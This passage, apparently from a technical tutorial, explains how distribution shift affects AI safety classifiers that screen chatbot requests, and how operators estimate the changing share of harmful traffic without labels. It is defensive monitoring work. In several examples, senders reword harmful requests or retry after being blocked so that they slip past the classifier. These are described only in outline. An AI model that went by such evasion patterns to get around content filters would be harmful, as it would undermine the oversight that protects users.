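This happens in Change C. Its true-positive rate of 40% could arise if 5,000 harmful requests keep the old wording and the classifier still flags 4,000 of them, while another 5,000 use a wording it never flags. P(x|harmful) has changed, so this is class-conditional shift rather than prior shift.

Whether Change C is also covariate shift depends on the new wording. Misspellings or a crude code that any reader can understand don't change P(y|x), because the text would always have been harmful and the classifier just hasn't learned to recognise it. But if the senders adopt a harmless phrase that 5,000 benign users also send each day, and the labels record the sender's aim, the probability of harm for that phrase rises from zero to one half and all four distributions change.

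González and colleagues describe a medical counterpart, in which a virus mutates and produces different symptoms. They leave such cases out of their experiments because no distribution stays fixed, which makes the problem essentially unlearnable. Change C is a little easier because benign requests look the same as before and the false-positive rate stays at 1%. That rate helps in assessing the downside of blocking, but not in finding the 6,000 harmful requests that got through.

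### One kind of harm grows

The harmful class contains several categories, which rarely grow at the same rate. Suppose the 5,000 harmful requests in the running example were half about weapons and half about fraud, and the classifier caught 95% of the weapons requests and 65% of the fraud requests, or 80% overall. Fraud then rises to 12,500 requests. The base rate is now 1.5%, as in Change A, but the true-positive rate has fallen to 70%. If weapons requests had grown by the same amount instead, it would have risen to 90%. Weapons, fraud and benign requests each look the same as before, but the mix within the harmful class has changed, which changes P(x|harmful).

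González and colleagues call this local covariate shift. In their example, ecologists use a camera to photograph plankton and count broad groups of species. A group often grows because a single species within it does. If the ecologists counted species instead, they would see ordinary prior shift. Under local covariate shift, P(y|x) stays roughly fixed, although an abrupt rise in one category can change it where that category resembles the other class.

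Detection rates differ widely between harm categories in practice. Sandoval and Topcu added ten harm categories, one at a time, to a stream of traffic guarded by Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier. The share of unsafe material it missed ranged from 0.105 to 0.409, depending on the category.

Separate scores for each category, like those of OpenAI's moderation endpoint, let an operator treat each category as its own prior-shift problem. The same difficulty can occur within a category, because fraud includes both romance scams and fake invoices, and the mix of the two can change. González and colleagues note that, in theory, one could keep splitting until everything counted as prior shift, so they require a limited number of real subgroups. They also find it hard to imagine a realistic case in which the mix changes inside one class while the base rate stays the same. Change B is close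 to such a case, because the thriller alters only the benign requests and the harmful share of traffic stays at 0.5%.

### The policy changes

A company may rewrite its rules while its users behave as before, so the same text gets a different label. This is concept shift, because P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not. The base rate and P(x|y) usually change too, because some items have moved from one class to the other.

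Suppose a new clause changes 5,000 daily requests from benign to harmful, and the classifier scores them like ordinary benign traffic, flagging 50. It now catches 4,050 of 10,000 harmful requests, so the true-positive rate has dropped to 40.5%. The damage is almost the same as in Change C, but the dashboard still shows 13,950 flags and every score is unchanged. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme example of a world in which all cats become dogs by decree, a change nobody could detect from the pictures alone.

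Sandoval and Topcu measured a gap of this kind. They added a safety-policy clause that prohibits an assistant from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing explicitly harmful. Two of their three classifiers had not been trained on such a clause. On the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, those two caught violations of it about twelve percentage points less often than violations of clauses they had been trained on. The third, WildGuard, had been trained on such a clause and caught 91% of the violations.

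Concept shift can happen without a written change, because a new team of annotators or a new judge model can apply the old wording differently. When the annotators in *Paved with True Intents* relabelled the same WildGuardMix prompts, more than a quarter of the labels changed and the harmful share rose by 2.9 points.

### The model changes under the same traffic

Sometimes none of the four distributions changes. Users, requests and rules stay the same, but the vendor updates the classifier, or the language model whose internal representation the classifier uses as input. The same text then gets a different score. Jigsaw's Perspective API changed like this in May 2022. To an operator who sees only scores, both classes of request appear to have changed at once.

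Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated an update to the underlying model. They used 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments on news sites. Two Qwen language models turned each comment into an embedding, a list of 896 or 1,024 numbers scaled to length 1. The team trained a linear classifier on the embeddings, froze it, and then perturbed the test embeddings by increasing amounts.

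Before any disturbance, the classifier ranked a toxic comment above a non-toxic one 85% to 90% of the time. Disturbances below size 0.01 lowered this rate by less than 5%, but at 0.028 it was 49.75%, no better than chance. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so monitoring it would have revealed little of the problem. Of the classifier's errors, 72% had confidence above 0.8. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 1.2% to 22.6% at the largest disturbance.

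These numbers come from an artificial disturbance, and Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may behave differently. The disturbance is also larger than they suggest. They equate a size of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree, but their formula for random noise adds an independent error of that size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The total error has a length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, which turns an embedding of length 1 by roughly 31 degrees. They report a similar collapse when they pushed every embedding in one fixed direction. That is hard to explain, because the same push adds nearly the same amount to every score of a linear classifier and should barely change the ranking.

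Sahoo and colleagues also report that models trained to follow instructions are harder to safeguard, but they compare a 4-billion-parameter instructed model with a 0.6-billion-parameter base model, so size could account for the difference. They still show that a frozen classifier can fail while staying confident if its inputs change enough, but they don't establish how much a routine update changes those inputs.

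### Blocking changes the traffic

The classifier also affects the behavior of the people it scores. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a lender who discovers that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans. Once the lender starts favouring Oxfords, every applicant wears them, so shoes no longer predict repayment.

Suppose a chatbot's classifier blocks 4,000 of 5,000 harmful requests, and the senders of half the blocked requests try again in words that get through. Harmful requests rise to 7,000, and the true-positive rate falls from 80% to 57%. If the other blocked senders leave for good, the base rate falls in the following weeks. Blocking changes P(y) in both cases, and the retries also change P(x|harmful).

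Blocking also affects which requests are logged. If the operator stores only requests that passed, the log for an ordinary day in the running example holds 986,050 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, so the base rate is 0.1% instead of 0.5%. Blocking depends only on the score, and the score depends only on the text, so P(y|x) is the same in the log as in the traffic. This is covariate shift, but the log contains no requests that scored above the threshold.

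Deletion after human review does more damage. Suppose reviewers see the 400 requests that score around 0.50, half of them harmful, and delete 150 of the harmful ones. The log then holds 50 harmful and 200 benign requests, so a score of 0.50 appears to mean a 20% chance of harm. Deletion here depended on both the text and the label. Schölkopf and colleagues, citing Amos Storkey, list this kind of selection among the cases where both the cause and the mechanism appear to change. Wu and Resnick's estimate of toxicity was lower for Reddit than for the other two platforms they studied, but their Reddit data excluded comments that moderators had removed.

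The table shows how each distribution changes in these cases. "Harmful only" means that harmful items look different as a group and benign items do not.

| Case | P(y) | P(x) | P(x given y) | P(y given x) | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share rises, text settles every label | Changes | Changes | Fixed | Fixed | Prior and covariate shift |
| More senders with harmful aims, label records the aim | Changes | Changes | Fixed | Changes | Prior shift |
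| More senders with harmful aims, label records a reading of the text | Usually changes | Changes | Usually changes | Fixed | Covariate shift |
| Harmful requests reworded, readers see through it | May change | Changes | Harmful only | Fixed | Class-conditional and covariate shift |
| Harmful requests reworded in borrowed innocent phrases, label records the aim | May change | Changes | Harmful only | Changes | Class-conditional shift |
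| One harm category grows | Changes | Changes | Harmful only | Roughly fixed | Class-conditional shift, close to covariate shift |
| Policy or annotators change | Usually changes | Fixed | Changes | Changes | Concept shift |
| Classifier or embedding model updated | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | No shift in traffic; the scores change |
| Blocked senders return with new wording | Changes | Changes | Harmful only | Depends on the wording | Class-conditional shift |
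| Log keeps only requests below the threshold | Changes | Changes | Changes | Fixed | Covariate shift, with no coverage above the threshold |
| Reviewers delete the harm they confirm | Changes | Changes | Harmful only | Changes | Class-conditional shift, in the log only |

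## Estimating the new base rate without labels

The odds formula corrects every score after prior shift, but it requires the new base rate, and live traffic is unlabeled. Label-shift estimators infer the base rate from the classifier's own outputs. Under prior shift, the score distributions for harmful and benign requests each stay the same. The live scores are therefore a mixture of two distributions that the operator already has from the reference data, and the only unknown is the proportion of each. Every method below depends on these two distributions staying fixed, so the worked examples use Change A, where they do.

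### Correcting the count of flags

One estimate of the base rate is the share of requests that the classifier flags. González and colleagues call this "classify and count" and use it as the baseline that any serious method should beat. In Change A it gives 2.185%, while the true rate is 1.5%, because the classifier's 21,850 flags include 9,850 benign requests and it misses 3,000 harmful ones.

Adjusted counting removes both errors. Every flag falls on either a harmful request or a benign one, so:

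share flagged = base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the base rate gives:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In Change A, the formula gives (2.185% − 1%) ÷ 0.79 = 1.5%, which is correct. On an ordinary day, it gives (1.395% − 1%) ÷ 0.79 = 0.5%.

The operator measures the share of harmful requests and the share of benign requests that the classifier flags in the reference data. Under prior shift, these two rates still apply to the new data. They must differ, or the formula divides by zero. For example, a classifier that flagged 5% of harmful requests and 5% of benign ones would flag 5% of all requests whatever the base rate.

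Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) report that only after submitting *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* they learned that epidemiologists had published a version of their method in 1966, in work comparing a screening test with a more reliable one.

### Several kinds of harm

Lipton and colleagues extended the formula to any number of classes and called the result black-box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's outputs and never looks inside it. The operator first tabulates the classifier's verdicts against the true labels in the reference data. This table is the confusion matrix, and its entry C(i,j) is the share of all reference items that get verdict i and truly belong to class j. Let w(j) be the new share of class j divided by its old share. Under prior shift, each verdict gives one equation:

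live share of verdict i = C(i,1) × w(1) + C(i,2) × w(2) + … + C(i,k) × w(k)

With k classes there are k equations and k unknowns. Multiplying the live verdict shares by the inverse of the matrix gives each w(j), and multiplying w(j) by the old share of class j gives its new share. For one harmful and one benign class, this is the same as adjusted counting.

The earlier example in which fraud requests rose from 2,500 to 12,500 a day, while weapons requests stayed at 2,500, shows why the extra classes help. Suppose the classifier now names the kind of harm it finds, and the reference data show how often each kind of request gets each verdict:

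| Verdict | Weapons requests | Fraud requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 90% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Fraud | 5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| No flag | 5% | 35% | 99% |

The dashboard shows 7,800 weapons flags and 12,550 fraud flags. Write W and F for the true numbers of weapons and fraud requests among the day's 1,000,000:

0.90 W + 0.05 F + 0.005 (1,000,000 − W − F) = 7,800

0.05 W + 0.60 F + 0.005 (1,000,000 − W − F) = 12,550

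The solution is W = 2,500 and F = 12,500. A single combined flag could not have given this solution, because the overall true-positive rate had fallen from 80% to 70% without anyone knowing.

Lipton and colleagues' method also requires that every class in live traffic appear in the reference data and that the matrix be invertible, meaning that no class's column is a weighted sum of the others. If a classifier gave hate speech and harassment the same verdicts in the same proportions, any split between them would fit the live counts equally well. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes and estimating their total. They also suggest replacing verdicts with average probabilities, which helps when a class is so rare that the classifier never predicts it.

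A matrix that is barely invertible is nearly as troublesome, because inverting it magnifies small errors. Lipton and colleagues give a bound on the squared error that grows as 1/σ², where σ is the matrix's smallest singular value, a measure of how close it is to having no inverse. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only the share of the rarest class, here 0.005. The bound applies only when the number of labelled examples, n, exceeds 80 log(n)/σ², or roughly 90 million for the classifier in the running example. It is much looser than the method's real error, but it correctly reflects that a rare class makes estimation difficult.

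Chance errors can also push a weight below zero. Lipton and colleagues reset negative weights to zero before using them. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a regularised variant, which adds a penalty that grows as the weights move away from 1. The penalty pulls the estimate towards no change. This makes the estimate more stable when the reference set is small, but it can understate a real change.

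### How rare harm limits precision

The formulas treat the error rates as known, while the operator has only measurements of them. Suppose the reference data contain 10,000 benign requests. The classifier should flag about 100, but chance moves that number by about 10 either way. If it flags 110, the operator records a false-positive rate of 1.1%, and on an ordinary day adjusted counting returns 0.37% instead of 0.5%. If it flags 90, the answer is 0.63%. The typical size of this chance error, its standard error, is:

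√(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.13 percentage points

That is a quarter of the base rate itself. The other measurements matter far less:

| What the operator measures | Sample | Standard error it adds to a base rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 10,000 benign reference requests | 0.13 points |
| True-positive rate | 500 harmful reference requests | 0.01 points |
| Share flagged | One day's 1,000,000 live requests | 0.015 points |

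Live traffic is plentiful, but more of it would not reduce the error in the first row. The operator would need about 63,000 labelled benign requests to reduce that error to 0.05 points, a tenth of the base rate.

Lipton and colleagues advise building a reference set with equal numbers from each class when nothing is known about future traffic. An operator who knows that harm is rare can get a more precise estimate by using mostly benign examples. With 20,000 labels, the standard error is 0.13 points if they are split evenly and 0.09 if 400 are harmful and 19,600 are benign.

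The same error in the estimated false-positive rate affects every day's base-rate estimate, so it nearly cancels when the operator subtracts one day's estimate from another's. In Change A, the estimated rise is 1.0 point with a standard error of about 0.03. But the odds formula uses the ratio of the two estimates, which the error still distorts. With 110 false positives in the reference set, the estimates are 0.37% and 1.38%, so the base rate appears to have risen by a factor of 3.7. With 90, the factor appears to be 2.6. The true factor is 3. An operator who has a good independent estimate of the old base rate, from labelling a random sample, should therefore add the estimated rise to it instead of dividing one noisy estimate by another.

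### Matching the distribution of scores

A flag discards most of the information in the score, because a request just above the threshold counts the same as one the classifier is nearly sure is harmful. Distribution matching keeps more of that information by comparing histograms of scores. The operator stores one histogram for harmful reference requests and another for benign ones, then finds the mixture of the two closest to the live histogram.

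Suppose the operator sorts requests into a low band below the threshold and middle and high bands above it. The middle and high bands together still hold 80% of harmful requests and 1% of benign ones.

| Band | Share of harmful requests | Share of benign requests | Chance of harm before any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 99% | 0.10% |
| Middle | 50% | 0.9% | 21.8% |
| High | 30% | 0.1% | 60.1% |

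Each candidate base rate predicts how many of a day's million requests should land in each band, and the operator compares the predictions with what Change A produced:

| Band | Predicted at 0.5% | Predicted at 1% | Predicted at 1.5% | Predicted at 2% | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 986,050 | 982,100 | 978,150 | 974,200 | 978,150 |
| Middle | 11,455 | 13,910 | 16,365 | 18,820 | 16,365 |
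| High | 2,495 | 3,990 | 5,485 | 6,980 | 5,485 |

Real histograms never match exactly, so the method needs a measure of distance. González and colleagues describe HDy, which uses the Hellinger distance. For each band, HDy subtracts the square root of the live share from the square root of the predicted share and squares the difference. It then adds up these squares across all bands. A later method, DyS, lets the user choose another distance.

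The choice of distance affects how much each band counts. If the operator compares the 1% prediction with live traffic by squaring the plain differences in counts, about two thirds of the distance comes from the low band, where a gap of 3,950 requests is well under half a percent of the total. If the operator takes square roots of the counts before subtracting, the low band contributes under 2%, and nearly all the distance comes from the bands where harmful requests make a visible difference.

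In this example, using all three bands reduces the standard error contributed by the 10,000 benign examples from 0.13 to about 0.10 points. Using only the high band reduces it to about 0.105, because so few benign requests reach that band. An operator can therefore estimate the base rate at a stricter threshold than the one used for blocking. The estimate becomes unreliable if the band is too narrow, though, and even in this example the reference set would contain only about ten benign examples in the high band.

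### Expectation-maximisation

The 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues that gave the odds correction its general form also showed how to estimate an unknown base rate. Their procedure, expectation-maximisation, needs no histograms. It alternates between correcting the scores with a guessed base rate and improving the guess from the corrected scores. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) gives the two steps. Let s be a request's calibrated score, b₀ the old base rate and b the current guess, which starts at b₀.

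**Expectation step.** Apply the odds correction to every live score, with the current guess as the new base rate:

corrected score = (b ÷ b₀) × s ÷ [(b ÷ b₀) × s + ((1 − b) ÷ (1 − b₀)) × (1 − s)]

**Maximisation step.** Set the new guess to the average of the corrected scores over all live requests.

In Change A the live bands hold 978,150, 16,365 and 5,485 requests, and the old base rate is 0.5%. In the first round the guess equals the old base rate, so the correction changes nothing. The average score is (978,150 × 0.10% + 16,365 × 21.8% + 5,485 × 60.1%) ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.786% before rounding the scores. The second round uses 0.786% as the guess:

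| Round | Guess at the start | Corrected score, low band | Middle band | High band | New guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500% | 0.10% | 21.8% | 60.1% | 0.786% |
| 2 | 0.786% | 0.16% | 30.6% | 70.4% | 1.043% |
| 3 | 1.043% | 0.21% | 36.9% | 76.0% | 1.229% |
| After many rounds | 1.500% | 0.31% | 45.8% | 82.0% | 1.500% |

The first round removes 29% of the error, and the third removes 41% of the error that remains. Each later round removes nearly half of what is left, and after ten rounds the estimate rounds to 1.50%. At that point the corrected scores average to the same base rate the operator used to correct them, so the estimate stops changing.

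The first round on its own is a method that González and colleagues call probabilistic classify and count, which averages the scores. In Change A it gives 0.786%, which is too low because the scores still reflect the old base rate. The adjustment used for flags corrects this error. Harmful reference requests have an average score of 28.97% and benign ones 0.357%, so the adjusted estimate is (0.786% − 0.357%) ÷ (28.97% − 0.357%) = 1.5%.

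Expectation-maximisation finds the base rate under which the live scores would have been most probable. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the logarithm of this probability is a concave function of the class shares, so the procedure can't get stuck at a secondary peak, and any standard optimiser will find the same answer. González and colleagues note that the method performed best in a 2022 data challenge on estimating class shares.

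### Why the scores must be calibrated

Adjusted counting works with badly calibrated scores because it measures how often the classifier flags each class and doesn't treat scores as probabilities. Expectation-maximisation does treat them as probabilities, so calibration errors can bias its estimate. Suppose the scores in the low band are 0.3% when the true rate of harm there is 0.1%. Because that band holds almost all the traffic, expectation-maximisation started from the true base rate of 0.5% would settle at about 2.1%, even if nothing had changed.

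Part of the problem is the figure used for the old base rate. Saerens and colleagues took it from the labels, which gives 0.5%. Alexandari and colleagues instead use the average of the calibrated scores over the reference data, which gives 0.70%. They prove that, when nothing has changed, the procedure returns its starting point if and only if the starting point is this average. With this average, the estimate in the example stays at 0.70% on an ordinary day and reaches about 2.1% in Change A. Both estimates are too high, but the increase between them, a factor of 3.0, is correct.

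A better remedy is to calibrate the scores first. The usual technique, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a single number to make its predictions more or less confident. Alexandari and colleagues found that after this step, the average prediction for a class often still differs from the class's true share. Also adding a constant for each class, a method they call bias-corrected temperature scaling, removed most of this error. With two classes, this is the same as Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept. Expectation-maximisation with this calibration outperformed both the confusion-matrix method and its regularised variant on handwritten digits, small photographs and eye scans for diabetic damage.

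Garg and colleagues explain the result by showing that the two approaches have the same structure. Both reduce each input to a summary, then look for the class shares that make the reference summaries match the live ones. The confusion-matrix method uses the verdict as its summary, and expectation-maximisation uses the calibrated score. If the scores are calibrated, both methods have a unique answer under the same condition, that the matrix of average probabilities is invertible.

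When the maximum-likelihood calculation was run on verdicts alone, it performed about as badly as the confusion-matrix method, so its advantage had come from the finer summary and not from the different way of matching. The same happens in the running example. If expectation-maximisation receives only two scores, 28.7% for flagged requests and 0.1% for the rest, it converges to exactly the 1.5% that adjusted counting gives.

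In tests by Garg and colleagues on synthetic data and images, maximum likelihood with calibrated scores lowered squared error by a factor of two to ten. In the running example, the three bands lower the squared error from benign reference examples by a factor of about 1.7, so a safety team should not count on a tenfold gain. Garg and colleagues also split the error into a part that shrinks as live traffic accumulates and a part that depends on how well the scores match the reference data. More live traffic does not reduce the second part.

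*A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (Chow, 2022) introduces an estimator and proves that, as samples grow, no other estimator in a large family that includes adjusted counting and maximum likelihood has a smaller variance. In the paper's experiments, the improvement over other estimators was especially large when unlabelled examples far outnumbered labelled ones, as they do for an operator with millions of live requests and a few thousand labels.

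### Work since 2025

Researchers have recently tried to estimate the base rate more accurately from the same scores, give reliable uncertainty ranges for their estimates, and determine how much contamination an estimate can tolerate.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes a method that updates its estimate one item at a time. It starts by counting the predicted classes of the items that the classifier is most confident about. It then takes the remaining items from most to least confident, corrects each one's probabilities using the class shares counted so far, and adds its most likely class to the count. After a final pass over all the data, the counts give the estimate.

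On ten-class photographs with a moderate shift and 2,500 labelled examples, the mean squared error in the class weights was 0.00057 after bias-corrected calibration, compared with 0.00123 for expectation-maximisation and 0.00147 for the regularised confusion-matrix method. Without calibration, the regularised method had a lower error than the other two, which supports using it when an operator cannot calibrate well.

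The method is a poor fit for rare harm. In the three-band example, the most confident predictions are all in the low band and all benign, so the running share of harmful requests starts at zero. Every later correction multiplies the probability of harm by zero, so the final estimate is zero, both in Change A and on any other day. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on image sets with ten classes, where this problem would seldom arise.

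Reporting the base rate as a range shows uncertainty that a single number can hide. With 1,000 benign reference requests, about one sample in seven will contain 14 or more false positives instead of the expected 10. Adjusted counting then gives a negative base rate on an ordinary day, and an operator who resets it to zero would report that nobody is sending harmful requests. A Bayesian estimator treats the error rates as uncertain and returns a probability for each possible base rate. With flat priors and 14 false positives, it would put 95% of the probability between zero and about 0.7%, a range that includes the true 0.5%.

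Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, list Bayesian versions of adjusted counting, expectation-maximisation and histogram matching. The last works only for two classes, which is enough for a single harm score. They add a version that replaces histograms with smooth curves. Ordinary smoothing spreads some probability below 0 and above 1, where no score can fall. This problem is worst for scores near the ends of the scale, and almost all of a safety classifier's benign traffic scores near one end.

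One method smooths the logarithms of the ratios between class probabilities, after moving every probability slightly towards the middle so that values near zero do not produce extreme logarithms. Across 42 datasets of text, tables and images, it was competitive with the best alternatives and often better than ordinary smoothing. The method also widens or narrows the resulting range with a setting chosen on held-out data, because a model that fits imperfectly can give too narrow a range.

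*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) applies the Bayesian approach to the many-class confusion matrix. The model links similar classes, so evidence about them can improve the estimate for a rare class. On a ten-class photograph set, the summed absolute error in the class shares was 0.025, against 0.052 for the best competing method. On a set with a hundred classes, the errors were 0.22 and 0.71. The method might help a safety system with a dozen related categories of harm, but a classifier with one harm score has no similar classes to link.

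Expectation-maximisation also came last in Kimura's tests, behind even the plain confusion-matrix method, while a separately listed maximum-likelihood method came second. Garg and colleagues treat expectation-maximisation and maximum likelihood as the same estimator, so the gap probably comes from differences in how well each version's scores were calibrated.

An operator who re-estimates continuously has to choose how far back to look. Lipton and colleagues note that a longer window reduces chance error but makes the estimate less current. In the running example, an hour of traffic holds about 42,000 requests and adds a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a rise of 1 point. A seven-day window would reduce this error to under 0.01 points, but on the first day after the base rate tripled, its estimate would be only 0.64%. A longer window also doesn't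 reduce the error from the reference data, so there is little reason to wait a week. Zhang and colleagues leave streaming data to future work on their method.

Live traffic always contains a few requests unlike anything in the reference data. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) proves that the maximum likelihood estimate of the class shares degrades gradually as such requests become more common, whatever they look like. With two classes, accurate reference distributions and n live requests, the squared error in the class shares is at most a constant times the share of these unfamiliar requests plus a term of about 2 log(n/2)/n.

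This supports the method's reputation for robustness, but it guarantees little when harm is rare. With a million requests, the second term is about 26 in a million, and Lecestre's result implies a guarantee against significant damage from contamination only while the contaminated share is small compared with that. If 1,000 of the million requests were unfamiliar, the bound would allow an error of 1.6 percentage points in the base rate even with a constant of 1, which is more than Change A's entire 1.5%. The likely error is smaller. Under adjusted counting, 1,000 unfamiliar requests, all flagged, would add about 0.13 points, as much as the chance error from 10,000 benign examples.

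## What the estimators report when their assumption is false

All label-shift estimators assume that scores within each class, harmful and benign, are distributed as they were in the reference data. Change A satisfies this assumption, but the estimators still return a number under changes B and C, which violate it.

| | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
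| Share of requests flagged | 2.19% | 2.19% | 1.39% |
| Adjusted counting | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.49% |
| Average of the old calibrated scores | 0.79% | 0.79% | 0.50% |

The last row uses the three score bands from the earlier example and puts Change C's reworded requests in the lowest band.

In Change B, adjusted counting gives three times the true rate. An operator who trusted it would expect 12,000 of the day's 21,850 flagged requests to be harmful, when only 4,000 are. In Change C, it gives about half the true rate, so the operator would conclude that nothing had changed and that about 1,000 harmful requests were getting through, when 6,000 are.

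Nothing in the output shows that either estimate is wrong. Change B produces the same scores as Change A, so histogram matching finds a perfect fit at 1.5%, and expectation-maximisation converges to the same value. For Change C, a base rate of 0.49% predicts 11,424 requests in the middle band and 2,476 in the high band. The observed counts are 11,410 and 2,490, a difference well within chance. With 10,000 benign reference requests, the 95% range is about 1.2% to 1.8% for Change B and about 0.2% to 0.7% for Change C. Both ranges exclude the true rate because they account only for chance error in the counts.

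The size of the mistake follows from the formula for adjusted counting:

error = [base rate × change in true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × change in false-positive rate] ÷ (old true-positive rate − old false-positive rate)

In Change B, the false-positive rate rises by 0.79 points. Because nearly all traffic is benign, this makes the estimate 1 point too high. In Change C, the true-positive rate falls by 40 points, but this affects only the 1% of traffic that is harmful, so the estimate is 0.51 points too low. When harm is rare, a small rise in the false-positive rate can therefore distort the estimate more than a large fall in the true-positive rate.

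### Experiments on Amazon reviews

González and colleagues measured such errors across several kinds of shift, using a crawl of 233 million Amazon product reviews. They kept book and electronics reviews of at least 200 characters that some user had marked as useful. They counted four or five stars as positive and one or two as negative. For each experiment they trained a simple word-based classifier on 5,000 reviews, then estimated the share of positive reviews in test samples of 500. They drew 50 samples for each setting and repeated everything with ten training sets.

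The table gives the average gap between the estimated and true share, so 0.10 means ten percentage points. Ranges cover shifts in both directions. Half of the training reviews were positive in every row except the top one.

| What changed | Counting verdicts | Adjusted counting | Averaging probabilities | Histogram matching | Expectation-maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positives moves by 0.5, each class looks the same | 0.166–0.167 | 0.086–0.089 | 0.160–0.162 | 0.028–0.030 | 0.024–0.029 |
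| Share of books moves by 0.5, share of positives fixed | 0.019–0.021 | 0.025–0.029 | 0.013–0.014 | 0.028–0.030 | 0.023–0.030 |
| Books replace electronics or the reverse, share of positives fixed | 0.070–0.107 | 0.090–0.147 | 0.055–0.065 | 0.142–0.155 | 0.115–0.200 |
| Share of books moves by 0.5, share of positives by 0.25 | 0.070–0.097 | 0.022–0.038 | 0.101–0.122 | 0.022–0.033 | 0.022–0.031 |
| Books replace electronics or the reverse, share of positives moves by 0.25 | 0.029–0.231 | 0.053–0.225 | 0.085–0.213 | 0.080–0.203 | 0.086–0.236 |

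Under prior shift, expectation-maximisation is five or six times as accurate as averaging the classifier's probabilities. When one product category completely replaces the other and the share of positives stays at one half, averaging is more accurate, with an error of 0.06 to 0.07 compared with 0.12 to 0.20 for expectation-maximisation. Averaging uses the probabilities from the old calibration curve unchanged, while expectation-maximisation adjusts them as if every change in the scores came from a new base rate, even though the base rate here has not changed.

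The errors stay small until the replacement is nearly complete. When the share of books moves by half, every method stays within 0.03 of the true share of positives. That is reassuring for moderate changes in traffic, but this is probably an easy test because people praise a novel and a kettle in many of the same words. The true share of positives also stays between 25% and 75%, where an error of 0.03 is tolerable. In the running example, the same error would be six times the base rate.

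Averaging loses its advantage as soon as the share of positives also changes. With a partial change of product and a change of 0.25 in the share of positives, expectation-maximisation has an error of about 0.03 and averaging has an error of more than 0.10. With a complete change of product, the best method was different for each of the four combinations of direction. Counting the classifier's verdicts was best for one of them, with an error of 0.029, probably because two errors cancelled.

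González and colleagues also tested a shift within one class. They changed the share of positives by adding or removing only positive book reviews. Every method that corrects for the base rate did worse than under an equally large prior shift, while counting and averaging did better. When few positives remained, most were reviews of electronics, which the classifier recognised less well. It missed some of them, which offset its usual tendency to overestimate a class that has become rarer. González and colleagues call the improvement in counting and averaging accidental.

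The same kind of shift causes moderate error in the running example. When the share of harmful requests rises to 1.5% and the classifier has only a single combined flag, adjusted counting returns 1.31% if fraud drives the rise and 1.69% if weapons requests do. Both estimates are closer to the truth than the raw share of requests flagged, which is at least 2.04%.

A change in the labelling rule is harder to deal with. González and colleagues changed the number of stars that separates positive from negative between training and testing, and every method's error grew with the size of the change. The equivalent for a safety team is the earlier policy clause that relabels 5,000 benign requests a day as harmful. The clause doesn't change any scores, so every estimator still returns 0.5% when the true rate is 1%.

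### How far a strong classifier limits the damage

A simulation can hold one property exactly fixed, whereas real reviews mix several kinds of change. Wu and Resnick generated pairs of datasets, one old and one new, each with 20,000 items. In some pairs the scores within each class kept the same distribution, as prior shift requires. In others the calibration curve stayed the same. They then applied histogram matching, which relies on stable score distributions within each class, and averaging through the old calibration curve, which relies on a stable curve. For each pair they fitted the curve to at most 2,000 labelled items and repeated the process 1,000 times.

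| What stayed fixed | Classifier | True share, old data | True share, new data | Histogram matching | Averaging through the old curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

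Even the weak classifier gives an accurate estimate when the assumption is correct, but when it is false, the estimate is off by 3 to 7 points with the strong classifier and by 36 to 65 points with the weak one.

The estimate of 98% comes from a classifier whose scores barely distinguish positives from negatives. An item scoring 0 has about a 27% chance of being positive, and an item scoring 1 about a 38% chance. In the old data, high-scoring items make up about 23% of positives and 19% of negatives, but in the new data they make up 60% of all items. No mixture of the two classes comes near 60%, so the method estimates that nearly all items are positive, because positives have slightly more high scores. Its 95% interval, from 92% to 100%, is far from the true value.

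Averaging fails in the opposite direction, because its estimate can't leave the range of the calibration curve. In Wu and Resnick's example, the curve runs from 20% to 60%, so the estimate will lie between those figures whatever the new data look like. When the true rate jumps from 20% to 60%, averaging with the weak classifier moves the estimate by only four points.

Wu and Resnick's strong classifier has a calibration curve close to 0 or 1 at most scores. The safety classifier in the running example is not strong in this sense. It flags 80% of harm at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 60% of the requests in its highest band were harmful before any change. When harm is rare, a classifier can rank requests well and a wrong assumption can still make the estimates based on it inaccurate. This happens under Change B, where the calibration curve also moves, so neither method is right.

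### A year of toxicity estimates

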